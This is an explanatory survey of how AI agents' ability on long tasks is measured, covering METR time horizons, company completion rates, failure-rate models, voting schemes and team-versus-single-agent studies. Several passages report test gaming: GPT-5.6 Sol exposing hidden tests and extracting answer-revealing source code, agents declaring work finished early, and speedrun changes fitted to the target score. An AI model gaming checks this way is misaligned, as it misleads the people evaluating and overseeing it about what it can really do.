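| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |
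| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating runs discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The intervals widen because the test was running out of tasks that the best models fail. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) explains that METR can bracket a model's ability only if it has some tasks the model can do and some it can't. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few were left to set an upper limit on the estimate. The estimate also relies on few human timings for long tasks. Of the set's 228 tasks, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on only five of those. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour estimate literally (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*,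 2026). But in January she had guessed that the record would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, and by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too conservative.

A small number of tasks can also distort the curve. *How to game the METR plot* argues that the curve depended far too heavily on 14 samples in the original set. In its example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on nearly 60 percent of tasks of one to two hours, give or take 15 points, but METR put its 50 percent horizon at 59 minutes because the model failed every task between two and four hours, which lowered the whole curve.

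GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to measure because it cheated. METR (2026) tested it in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same harness. The model once hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the task's secret tests, and another time extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR normally counts such runs as failures, which gives an estimate of 11.3 hours, but the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Discarding the runs instead left no data for several informative long tasks, so the estimate's upper limit was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of these estimates as robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

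The pace of the trend largely survives these problems, according to ErnestScribbler (2026) in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. METR averages only the successful human attempts and treats the result as exact. The re-analysis allowed for failed attempts, tasks that few people had tried, and tasks that nobody had finished, and the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variant. The horizons themselves were less stable. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. For Opus 4.6, that would mean a horizon anywhere from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting the noise in the model's own results. The re-analysis could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If METR did, the doubling time could be wrong as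 well.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model that goes from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore advanced much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both increases are tenfold. Some of the speed at which models passed through the lower range may be due more to the tasks than to the models.

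By September, METR was relying less on the old set. For its pre-release check of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks over ten business days, including a version of the NanoGPT speedrun with a limited budget and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. The November update moved further from the old set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two tests that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers found none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The working-week figure therefore applies to tasks with a checkable answer, and there is no comparable figure for other tasks.

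### What agents finish inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to publish how often agents complete tasks from their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. These gains are large, but the agents are still far from handling a working week of research, since agents that could complete half of 40-hour tasks should complete well over half of these shorter ones.

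Success depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents completed 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 percent of those that involved launching one, and 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories: 69 percent for communication, 58 percent for analysis and 43 percent for building research infrastructure. Agents may do well at monitoring partly because it can take many hours without requiring many steps that build on each other.

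In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the technology writer Ramez Naam converts these reports into time horizons. He puts the 80 percent horizon at about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google, which published a similar chart when it released its Gemini Argon model. He raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's own data would give, to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the agents' tools. This adjustment works against his argument that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do, so if it is too generous, they exaggerate even more than he thinks.

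We can check the size of the number using the rates OpenAI published. If the two groups of tasks typically take 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric midpoints of their ranges), a logistic curve through the two October rates crosses 50 percent at about 2.2 hours and 80 percent at about 16 minutes. The match with Naam's adjusted number is partly luck, since this calculation uses the unadjusted rates, and a curve through two points is weak evidence about tasks far shorter than either. But an 80 percent horizon of minutes rather than hours seems right.

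The same calculation for March gives about 50 minutes at 50 percent and 13 minutes at 80 percent. By this rough estimate, the length of task that agents finish half the time more than doubled between March and October, while the length they finish 80 percent of the time barely changed. Naam also finds that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The 80 percent figure may be more useful to someone deciding whether to leave an agent alone with a job, because a person has to check the work of an agent that fails half the time.

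Naam's headline comparison is harder to accept as it stands. He says that METR-style estimates are 33 times the real figure at OpenAI and 41 times the real figure at Google. For OpenAI, that implies a horizon of almost nine hours at 80 percent reliability (33 times 16 minutes), which METR has not measured for any model in his comparison. The longest 80 percent horizon on the METR chart he reproduces is four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. The longer figures come from a rule of thumb that converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into horizons, at about five points per doubling. If we compare METR's reported working week with the 2.2 hours from OpenAI's data, both at 50 percent, the gap is still very large, at about eighteenfold.

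### Why the two kinds of measurement disagree

Part of the gap comes from whose time is used to measure a task's length. METR hires people who have never seen the task, and it likens them to new employees or freelancers. Someone who has worked on the same code for a year may need a small fraction of the time because they already know the code. Naam cites an estimate that the difference can be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's hours refer to its own researchers, a tenfold difference would turn METR's 40-hour tasks into four-hour ones, and the gap would shrink from eighteenfold to less than twofold. Tenfold is the top of the range, though, so familiarity probably explains a good part of the gap but not all of it.

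The same lack of context affects the agent. In METR's tests, the instructions contain everything the agent needs to know. An OpenAI researcher, however, may ask for "the same analysis as last time, but for the new model", and leave the agent to find out what happened last time, which choices were deliberate, and which colleague has since changed the data. METR's tasks compare agents and contractors fairly because both start with the same information, but in an office the human already has context that the agent lacks.

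METR's tasks are also cleaner than most work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes the differences METR listed in its original paper: a program can score every task, no task involves other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the graph is almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That is too strong, because METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different starting levels. But the objection is a good reason not to read the horizon as the length of an office task, since METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

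Automatic scoring also makes agents look more capable, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged results as a whole instead of by program. A bug fix can pass every test and still be code that no colleague would accept. TechRadar reports the same problem at OpenAI, where work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. Training probably widens the gap between automatic scores and overall quality, because companies train models by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. Models therefore get the most practice at the kind of work that METR can most easily test.

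One weakness of the company figures is that the tasks change from month to month. OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, and the company warns that their choices may have changed as the agents improved. The rise from 23 to 46 percent understates the improvement if the researchers now delegate harder work, and overstates it if they have learned to avoid requests that tend to fail. METR gives every model the same tasks, so its trend doesn't have this problem, even if those tasks are unlike the ones people do at work.

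An outside test on real work avoids some of the faults of both. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's everyday work. None of the six, which included the top two models on Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

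## Why do long runs go wrong, and does running longer keep helping?

Agents fail more often on longer tasks. The simplest explanation is that each step is another chance to make a mistake. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and never repairs a mistake, its chance of completing *n* steps correctly is 0.99^*n*. That chance falls to half after 69 steps and to 1 percent after about 460.

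For the same reason, a small gain in accuracy per step lets an agent complete much longer tasks. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* calculates that an agent with accuracy *p* per step can take about ln *s* / ln *p* steps before its chance of having made no errors drops to *s*. That chance falls to 50 percent after 69 steps when *p* is 99 percent, and after 693 steps when *p* is 99.9 percent. Doubling the length from 69 steps requires half a percentage point of extra accuracy, and doubling it again requires a quarter of a point. Scores on short questions can therefore look almost flat while the length of the tasks that agents finish keeps doubling.

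### The half-life model

Most real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, measured them in human time instead. His model assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Success then halves over every fixed stretch of human time, as in radioactive decay, and METR's 50 percent time horizon is the agent's half-life. With a half-life of *h*, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is 2^(−*t*/*h*). Setting this to 0.8 gives the 80 percent horizon:

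*t* = *h* × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 0.32*h*

The 50 percent horizon has to be about three times as long as the 80 percent one, because an agent with an 80 percent chance of getting through each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³, or about 51 percent, chance of getting through all three. The 99 percent horizon is about one seventieth of the half-life, so an agent with a half-life of one hour would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about 52 seconds. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two. If it has a 50 percent chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25 percent chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

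METR's paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones, a larger gap than the factor of about three that Ord's model predicts. The ratio varies a good deal between models. The table includes ratios for two OpenAI models, calculated from the slopes that Zhao fitted to METR's data in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026).

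| Model | 80% horizon as a share of the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Prediction from a constant failure rate | 0.32 |
| GPT-5, from Zhao's slope | 0.29 |
| o3, from Zhao's slope | 0.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (59 and 15 minutes) | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (289 and 27 minutes) | 0.09 |

Ord considered the Claude 3.7 figure close enough, given the noise. The Opus 4.5 figure is harder to explain, because its 80 percent horizon is 27 minutes and a constant failure rate would put it at 93.

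In February 2026 Ord dropped the assumption that an agent's failure rate stays constant during a task. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted another researcher's analysis, which fitted a curve with one more parameter, *k*. The chance of success becomes 2^(−(*t*/*h*)^*k*), where *t* is the length of the task and *h* is the half-life, the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. When *k* is 1 this is the old model, and when *k* is below 1 the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The fitted values for agents clustered around 0.6, which makes the 80 percent horizon about 0.15 times the 50 percent horizon. At that value, an agent would succeed 20 percent of the time on a task four times as long as its half-life, compared with 6 percent under the old model. On tasks shorter than its half-life, it would do worse than the old model predicts. Ord warned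 that estimates for very high reliability remain deeply uncertain, because two curves that fit the data about equally well give 99 percent horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

People's success rates decline more slowly still, with a *k* of about 0.37. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hourly failure rate, they would succeed on 0.4 percent of 12-hour tasks, but they actually succeeded on more than 20 percent. (Ord's 2025 paper gives the constant-rate prediction as 6.25 percent, which is the figure for six-hour tasks, so the gap is larger than the paper states.) The slower decline may be because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes, or because the data mix people of different ability, in which case the strongest would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

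Zhao shows that the same problem affects the curves for agents. METR's long tasks are not longer versions of its short ones, so a curve across tasks can't show what happens within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and ten minutes on the other half. Its overall success rate is 47 percent on one-hour tasks and 44 percent on two-hour tasks. Its failure rate on each task is constant, but it seems to hardly ever fail after the first hour because it has already failed most of the hard tasks by then.

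Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations, under some assumptions. If the failure rate is constant, an agent should be as likely to succeed in two runs of a one-hour task as in one run of a two-hour task, because the total risk is the same. If the rate falls as a task goes on, the second hour is safer than the first, so the two-hour success should be more likely. Zhao applied this test to METR's data and found no model whose results clearly showed a falling rate. In the older of two data releases, the results for all five leading models suggested a rising rate. In the newer release, the results for nine of ten leading models did too, but none did when Zhao used only the tasks on which METR had timed people.

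A rising failure rate could mean that errors compound, or that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. Zhao suggests telling these apart by giving agents the same task cut off at several lengths. Until someone does that, the half-life is a reasonable rule of thumb near the 50 percent horizon, and there is little reason to think that an agent becomes safer to leave alone once it gets through the first few hours.

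### Catching errors

An agent that repairs its mistakes can usually run for longer before it fails. If it errs on 1 percent of steps but fixes nine out of ten errors before they do damage, the point at which its chance of success falls to half moves from 69 steps to 693. A model that made a tenth as many errors would achieve the same gain. If the agent fixes 99 out of 100 errors, that point is about 6,900 steps.

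This only works for mistakes the agent can notice and undo. A programming agent can restore an earlier version of a file, but an agent that sends a wrong invoice can't take it back. Models have become better at noticing mistakes. When METR's researchers compared 31 failed runs of GPT-4 with 32 failed runs of a later model, the later model was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the action that had failed. Both models did worse where the environment gave no clear feedback.

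With a test suite or another outside checker, the agent can redo each failed stage, as in the 50-stage example. Without one, a system can generate each step several times and choose the result by vote.

### A million steps without an error

The most extreme demonstration of voting uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *D* disks takes 2^*D* − 1 moves. In earlier experiments, leading models could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero beyond that.

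Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Their system, MAKER, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason before answering. It repeats four steps:

1. A program gives the model the overall strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and asks for the next move and the position that follows.
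2. The program throws away any answer that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format.
3. It keeps asking until one answer is three votes ahead of every other.
4. It records that move and puts the new position into a fresh prompt.

If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability 1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*). For ordinary short answers, the model's error rate was on the order of one in a thousand. At exactly that rate, the formula gives these results for the whole puzzle:

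| Required lead | Chance of a wrong move at each step | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote (no real voting) | 1 in a thousand | about 1 in 10^456 |
| 2 votes | about 1 in a million | 35% |
| 3 votes | about 1 in a billion | 99.9% |

The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so at this error rate, a puzzle with a thousand times as many steps would need a lead one vote larger.

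Voting works only when errors are mostly independent, and here they mostly were. In two separate runs on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, the model never got the same step wrong in both. But a few steps were unusually hard for no obvious reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10 percent of the time, often because the model had started reasoning in circles. Discarding these long answers removed many of the cases where two votes on the same step were both wrong.

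By the attempts test, MAKER beats single answers from the same model by a very large margin. Meyerson and colleagues present the result as a problem that a team can solve and a single agent can't. But MAKER's "agents" are separate calls that use no tools, exchange no messages and don't run in a loop, so the system amounts to repeated sampling at every step, with a conventional program that counts the votes and keeps track of the disks. A single agent that could write and run code would need only a short program to solve the puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and reply that they ruled out tools because they wanted to test reliability.

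The puzzle is also unusually well suited to voting. Every step has the same form, and the information needed for each step fits into a short prompt. With the strategy fixed, each step has exactly one right answer, so correct votes match character for character, which two good database designs almost never do. Most importantly, the researchers supplied both the strategy and the division into steps. They describe the experiment as a test of execution rather than insight.

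A single step that the model usually gets wrong would also be enough to ruin the run. If the model chose the same wrong move 60 percent of the time at that step, requiring a three-vote lead would produce the right move only 23 percent of the time, and requiring a ten-vote lead less than 2 percent. The method is therefore more likely to complete a million easy steps than 50 steps that include one the model usually gets wrong. Meyerson and colleagues have begun to test a version in which agents also propose and vote on how to divide the task. They report promising results on multiplying large numbers, which is still a task with exact answers.

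### Models that copy their own mistakes

MAKER starts every step with a fresh prompt, so the model never sees its earlier errors. In an ordinary long run, those errors stay in the context window and can lead to further errors.

The clearest evidence that models become less accurate as a conversation goes on comes from a deliberately easy task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model receives a list that pairs five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn the researchers give it one word, and it has to look up the number and add it to a running total, which requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models got the first turn right almost every time. But when they had to answer without reasoning, even the best of the first group tested, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50 percent chance of still being correct after 15 turns. If it had stayed 99 percent accurate on every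 turn, that chance would have taken about 69 turns to fall to 50 percent.

Either the length of the conversation or the mistakes in it could have caused this. To find out which, the researchers rewrote the history before turn 100 so that it contained a chosen share of wrong totals. With a fully correct history, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were still almost perfect at turn 100. As the share of wrong totals rose, their accuracy fell, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. This probably happens because models learn in training to continue a text's existing pattern, so after a series of wrong sums they tend to produce another. Larger models stayed more accurate in long conversations, but they did not handle earlier errors any better.

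Reasoning removed the effect in this experiment. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did equally well at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer back to the earlier answers. Deleting all but the most recent turns helped the models that didn't reason, though this works only when the current total is all they need. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well. It helped some models at first, but it filled up the context window, and the reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while rechecking.

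Newer models still have this problem to some extent. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a wrong answer already in the conversation, either as the model's own earlier reply or as the user's suggestion. Performance fell by 38 percent on spatial mathematics problems and 40 percent on programming problems. The tests used only 43 mathematics problems and 50 programming problems, and the model had already failed each of the programming problems once. In tests on several open models, performance dropped further as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

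Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering, using at most 2,048 tokens in this test, so some reasoning evidently doesn't fully protect a model from earlier wrong answers. But nobody told the models that those answers were wrong. A programming agent usually gets an error message, which gives it a reason to distrust what it wrote. Training can also help. When Nam and colleagues trained small models on conversations with planted mistakes, the models did 43 to 60 percent better in such conversations than models with the usual training. All three commercial models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and companies may have trained the problem out of their latest models.

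Starting over sometimes works better than repairing a failed attempt. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) gave small programming models up to eight further tries at a problem. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) did better with fresh attempts than when they were shown their own failed program. At 7 billion parameters, this advantage disappeared and repair did slightly better. Adding solved examples from other tasks to the prompt did no harm, so prompt length does not explain the smaller models' worse results with repair.

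Many harnesses restart agents with a clean context because the old one runs out of room, and these results give a second reason to do so. They also complicate the case for teams, because a subagent starts with an empty context window and none of the orchestrator's mistakes, but a single agent that restarts from good notes has the same advantage. If the notes record a mistaken conclusion as fact, though, the new session inherits the error.

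### What more money buys

Even if an agent avoids all these problems, extra time and tokens help only up to a point. METR has plotted agents' time horizons against the cost of running them. For people the line is nearly straight, because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much as a one-hour task. Each agent's curve rises at first and then levels off. On METR's chart, GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour of equivalent human work on 45-minute tasks. On two-hour tasks it costs about $120 per hour, roughly the same as a human engineer. METR had to estimate some of OpenAI's prices, so these amounts may be too high, but the levelling off doesn't depend on them.

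So time horizons may have grown partly because budgets grew. If each new model needs more money per hour of equivalent human work to reach its longer horizon, METR's trend shows what is possible rather than what is affordable. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replies on its blog that cost relative to human labour has not risen from one model to the next. This is compatible with curves that level off, because extra spending on one agent can bring less and less improvement while the next model can do longer tasks at the same cost relative to a person. In that case, the longer horizons come from better models rather than from longer runs of the old ones.

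The expenditure horizon is the budget at which this levelling off lets people catch up. METR's test case is the NanoGPT speedrun, where human effort is unusually well documented. METR counted 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Some of the ideas were deep, such as Muon, a training method later used in much larger commercial models. Others involved little more than installing a newer version of a library.

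In its July 2026 study, METR gave the six models 32 graphics processors each and up to five days to work. The harness had to push them to continue, because agents often declare a job finished before they have tried very hard. METR then reran the solutions many times, since training times vary by chance and an agent that tries hundreds of variants will sometimes get a lucky result. In the reruns, the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared. The other four models made real gains, and the lowest expenditure horizon among them was $600. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent, second to Opus 4.8's 1.5 percent.

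These horizons depend heavily on what people would charge for the same improvement, so METR also tried a lower and a higher figure than $2,500 per percent. Dividing each horizon by the assumed human cost gives the agent's approximate gain at that point:

| Human cost of a 1% gain | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain by then | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
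| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

The horizon for Opus 4.8 ranges from $120 to $14,400, so $3,300 is not a fixed property of the model. The gains from extra spending are more informative. Raising spending from $3,300 to $14,400 added only about 0.12 percentage points, a gain people could have produced for about $300 by METR's central estimate. For GPT-5.5, spending another $7,100 added almost nothing.

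Part of the expense came from METR's own harness. Experiments on the graphics processors made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs. METR thinks a better harness would need far fewer experiments, but doesn't expect it to raise the maximum gain much. The agents spent a lot of their effort on small adjustments. GPT-5.5, for example, tried about 650 variants, most of which changed the same few settings.

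The contest's maintainer judged that about 70 percent of the agents' ideas were good enough to accept, though these accounted for only 50 to 60 percent of the speed-up. Some of the rest worked only because they were fitted to the exact target score, such as stopping training the moment the score reached it. But the maintainer singled out GPT-5.5's redesign of how the program loads its data, which the model developed by studying the timings in its own logs. Before the study, an agent system called Station had found that the program was silently ignoring one of its settings, which people had missed for months.

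The study covers one problem, with one run per model. It also leaves out people who use agents as assistants, who may do better than people or agents alone.

### Why a second run may not double the gain

If $1,000 of agent work beats $1,000 of human work, it seems that a company should just run the agent again and again. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why this may fail. They compare possible improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person is slower but can reach the whole tree. If λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, the share still on the tree is

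λ*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ − *r*ₐ*x*ₐ) + (1 − λ)*e*^(−*r*ₕ*x*ₕ)

where *x*ₕ and *x*ₐ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and *r*ₕ and *r*ₐ are the rates at which each finds apples. Spending on agents appears only in the first term, so no amount of it can bring down the apples at the top.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them within the robot's reach. Every $1,000 spent on the robot picks half of the apples it can still reach, and every $1,000 spent on a person picks 5 percent of all the apples left. The first $1,000 yields 20 apples if spent on the robot and 5 if spent on the person. The robot's second $1,000 yields 10, its third 5 and its fourth 2.5. Two separate $1,000 robot runs that both start from the full tree do no better than one $2,000 run. Each picks 20 apples, but about 10 of those are the same, so together they find about 30 different ones.

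After $3,000, the robot has picked 35 apples. A person would now pick more than three for the next $1,000, so it pays to switch. The expenditure horizon is at about $10,000, where the robot and the person would each have picked 40 apples working alone. A company that kept the robot going until then would waste most of the last $7,000.

The model predicts that agents will do best on problems that no agent has worked on yet. The NanoGPT study started from a record that already included some improvements by agents, so it may understate what agents could have done with a version that only people had worked on. The developer Andrej Karpathy had better results in March 2026 on his own small training program. Over about two days, an agent tried around 700 changes, and about 20 of them added up to an 11 percent gain. Cunningham and Shetty also expect progress to come in jumps, when a new model can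 find improvements that earlier models couldn't and quickly uses them up. In one passage they estimate that agents in March 2026 could do about a week of professional work, and in another about a month. METR's later figure of $3,300 comes to 22 hours at $150 an hour.

In the model, the robot's reach stays the same however long it works, and picking one apple never helps with the next. If early results make later ones possible, as lemmas do for a proof, the reach grows during the run. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 showed little sign of this on NanoGPT, where most of their changes were adjustments that didn't lead to anything further.

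## Does a team of agents beat one agent given the same resources?

When spending more on one agent stops helping, a company can try splitting the money among several. Testing whether the split itself helps requires giving the team and the single agent the same total budget, because five agents that each use as many tokens as the single agent cost five times as much.

Few studies give teams and single agents fully equal resources, and those that come closest found no general advantage for teams. Teams did much better on some research that splits into separate searches, but in those comparisons either the teams used more tokens or the published accounts leave out how much each side used.

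### Dividing a fixed amount of reasoning

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the amount of reasoning. They used multi-hop questions, which require a chain of lookups where each depends on the one before, like "What is the capital of the country where this company's founder was born?" They took the questions from two collections, FRAMES and MuSiQue, and kept only the MuSiQue questions with four links.

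The resource they held equal was thinking tokens, meaning intermediate reasoning without the prompt or the final answer. Their "single agent" spends the whole budget in one call and has no tools, so it is really single-shot use with long reasoning. The teams split the same budget in five ways:

- Sequential: a planner breaks the question into ordered steps, workers take the steps in turn, and an aggregator writes the answer.
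- Parallel subtasks: a planner looks for parts that don't depend on each other, and workers do them at the same time.
- Roles: four workers all get the whole question. Two try to solve it, one collects facts and one looks for pitfalls.
- Debate: two workers answer separately and then criticise each other's answers.
- Ensemble: several workers answer separately, and a judge picks one answer.

The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across both collections and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

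| Thinking tokens | One model | Sequential | Parallel subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0 | 36.4 | 32.2 | 36.3 | 37.0 | 28.0 |
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

Most of the teams beat the single model at 100 tokens, which is too few for any useful reasoning. From 500 tokens the single model leads on average, though by 10,000 three of the team designs have almost caught up. The sequential team is still about four points behind. It works step by step like the single model but has to pass written messages between the steps, so this gap is the best available estimate of how much the messages lower the score.

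Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, was an exception to the averages. On MuSiQue, debate with Pro beat the single model by three to five points at every budget from 500 tokens up. Most of these leads are within the statistical noise, and Gemini did not keep closely to its budgets. The researchers could cap its thinking but couldn't make it use the full allowance. With a cap of 1,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash typically wrote 200 to 300 tokens of visible reasoning when it worked alone, while the sequential team wrote about twice as much. Flash still did better alone, with 33.1 percent right against the team's 28.7. Some of debate's lead with Pro may therefore come from extra thinking. When the prompt told Pro to weigh several readings of the question before answering, the gap shrank, and at 2,000 tokens it disappeared.

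### Why a message can't add information

Tran and Kiela explain the single model's advantage with a theorem from information theory, which says that a message can't contain more information about the answer than the document it came from. Suppose a document settles which of four equally likely cities is the answer. It then contains two bits of information about the answer. If one agent reads the document and can send another agent only a "yes" or a "no", the message carries at most one bit. The second agent can narrow the choice to two cities, and will guess right at most half the time. A longer message could preserve both bits.

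In general, let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* a message written from that context. The data processing inequality states that

*I*(*Y*; *M*) ≤ *I*(*Y*; *C*)

where *I* is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. It follows that the lowest error rate anyone could achieve from *C* is no higher than the lowest achievable from *M*. Somebody who has the full context can always write the message themselves and then do whatever its recipient would have done.

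This holds only if the message comes from the context alone. A subagent that opens a web page or runs a test sends back facts that were not in the lone agent's context. The lone agent could have opened the same page, but it may not have the time or the context window to open as many pages as ten subagents can.

The theorem also assumes ideal readers, but real models use a long context imperfectly. If a model can use only a damaged version of *C*, a message written from the undamaged version may contain more information. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the input to Qwen3-30B. When they masked 30 percent of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the single model still did better than the sequential team. At 70 percent, the team did better. Neither deleting tokens nor adding irrelevant sentences on a similar topic gave the team a lasting lead. Irrelevant sentences are the most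 realistic of the four kinds of damage, so the experiment is only weak evidence that teams handle the clutter of a real long run better than a single agent does.

The argument also leaves out the work needed to get an answer, which mutual information doesn't measure. For example, the product of two large primes determines its factors, so a message stating the factors adds no information in this sense, but it could save the recipient years of computing. A team can help by doing such work in parallel, even when everything it finds was already implied by the question.

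### One agent in every role

If the members of a team are copies of one model, they differ only in their instructions, tools and what they have seen. A single agent can therefore try to play all of them. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) describes how:

1. Put the task into one conversation.
2. Add the instructions for the first role and have the model respond.
3. If the response requests a tool, run the tool and add the result.
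4. Use the team's own rules to choose the next role, add its instructions below everything so far, and repeat until the workflow ends.

The paper proves that this gives the same results as separate agents under three conditions. The tools must always return the same output for the same input. The choice of the next role must depend only on the conversation and the tool results. The model must pick its tokens by a fixed rule, or with the same random numbers in both cases. Each step then puts the same text into the same model, so the outputs match.

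But the proof assumes that every role sees the whole history. In the birthday example, a single agent playing both roles would lose the advantage of tests written without seeing the code.

The experiments show how much this matters on ordinary benchmarks. The researchers took workflows designed by two automatic programs, an existing one called AFlow and their own, OneFlow, and ran each workflow both ways with GPT-4o mini. Averaging the scores on six sets of programming, mathematics and reading questions, and adding up the costs, gives a rough comparison:

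| Method | Average score | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 72.9 | – |
| One answer with step-by-step reasoning | 75.3 | – |
| AFlow, separate agents | 78.9 | $6.28 |
| AFlow, one agent in every role | 77.7 | $4.09 |
| OneFlow, separate agents | 79.0 | $2.14 |
| OneFlow, one agent in every role | 79.4 | $1.71 |

Most of the gain over a single answer remained when one agent carried out every step of the workflow, so that gain came from the steps rather than from having separate agents. The clearest exception was HotpotQA, a set of multi-hop reading questions, where AFlow's workflow scored 3.7 points lower with one agent.

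One agent is cheaper because a provider can store the model's computations for text it has already processed. A single agent adds text only at the end of its conversation, so the model can reuse the computations for everything earlier, whereas separate agents each have to process the shared material from scratch. The single-agent costs in the table are estimates that assume perfect reuse. When the researchers ran Qwen-3 8B themselves, the AFlow workflow took about as long with one agent as with several, and it solved 90.5 percent of a set of programming problems with one agent, compared with 86.8 percent with several.

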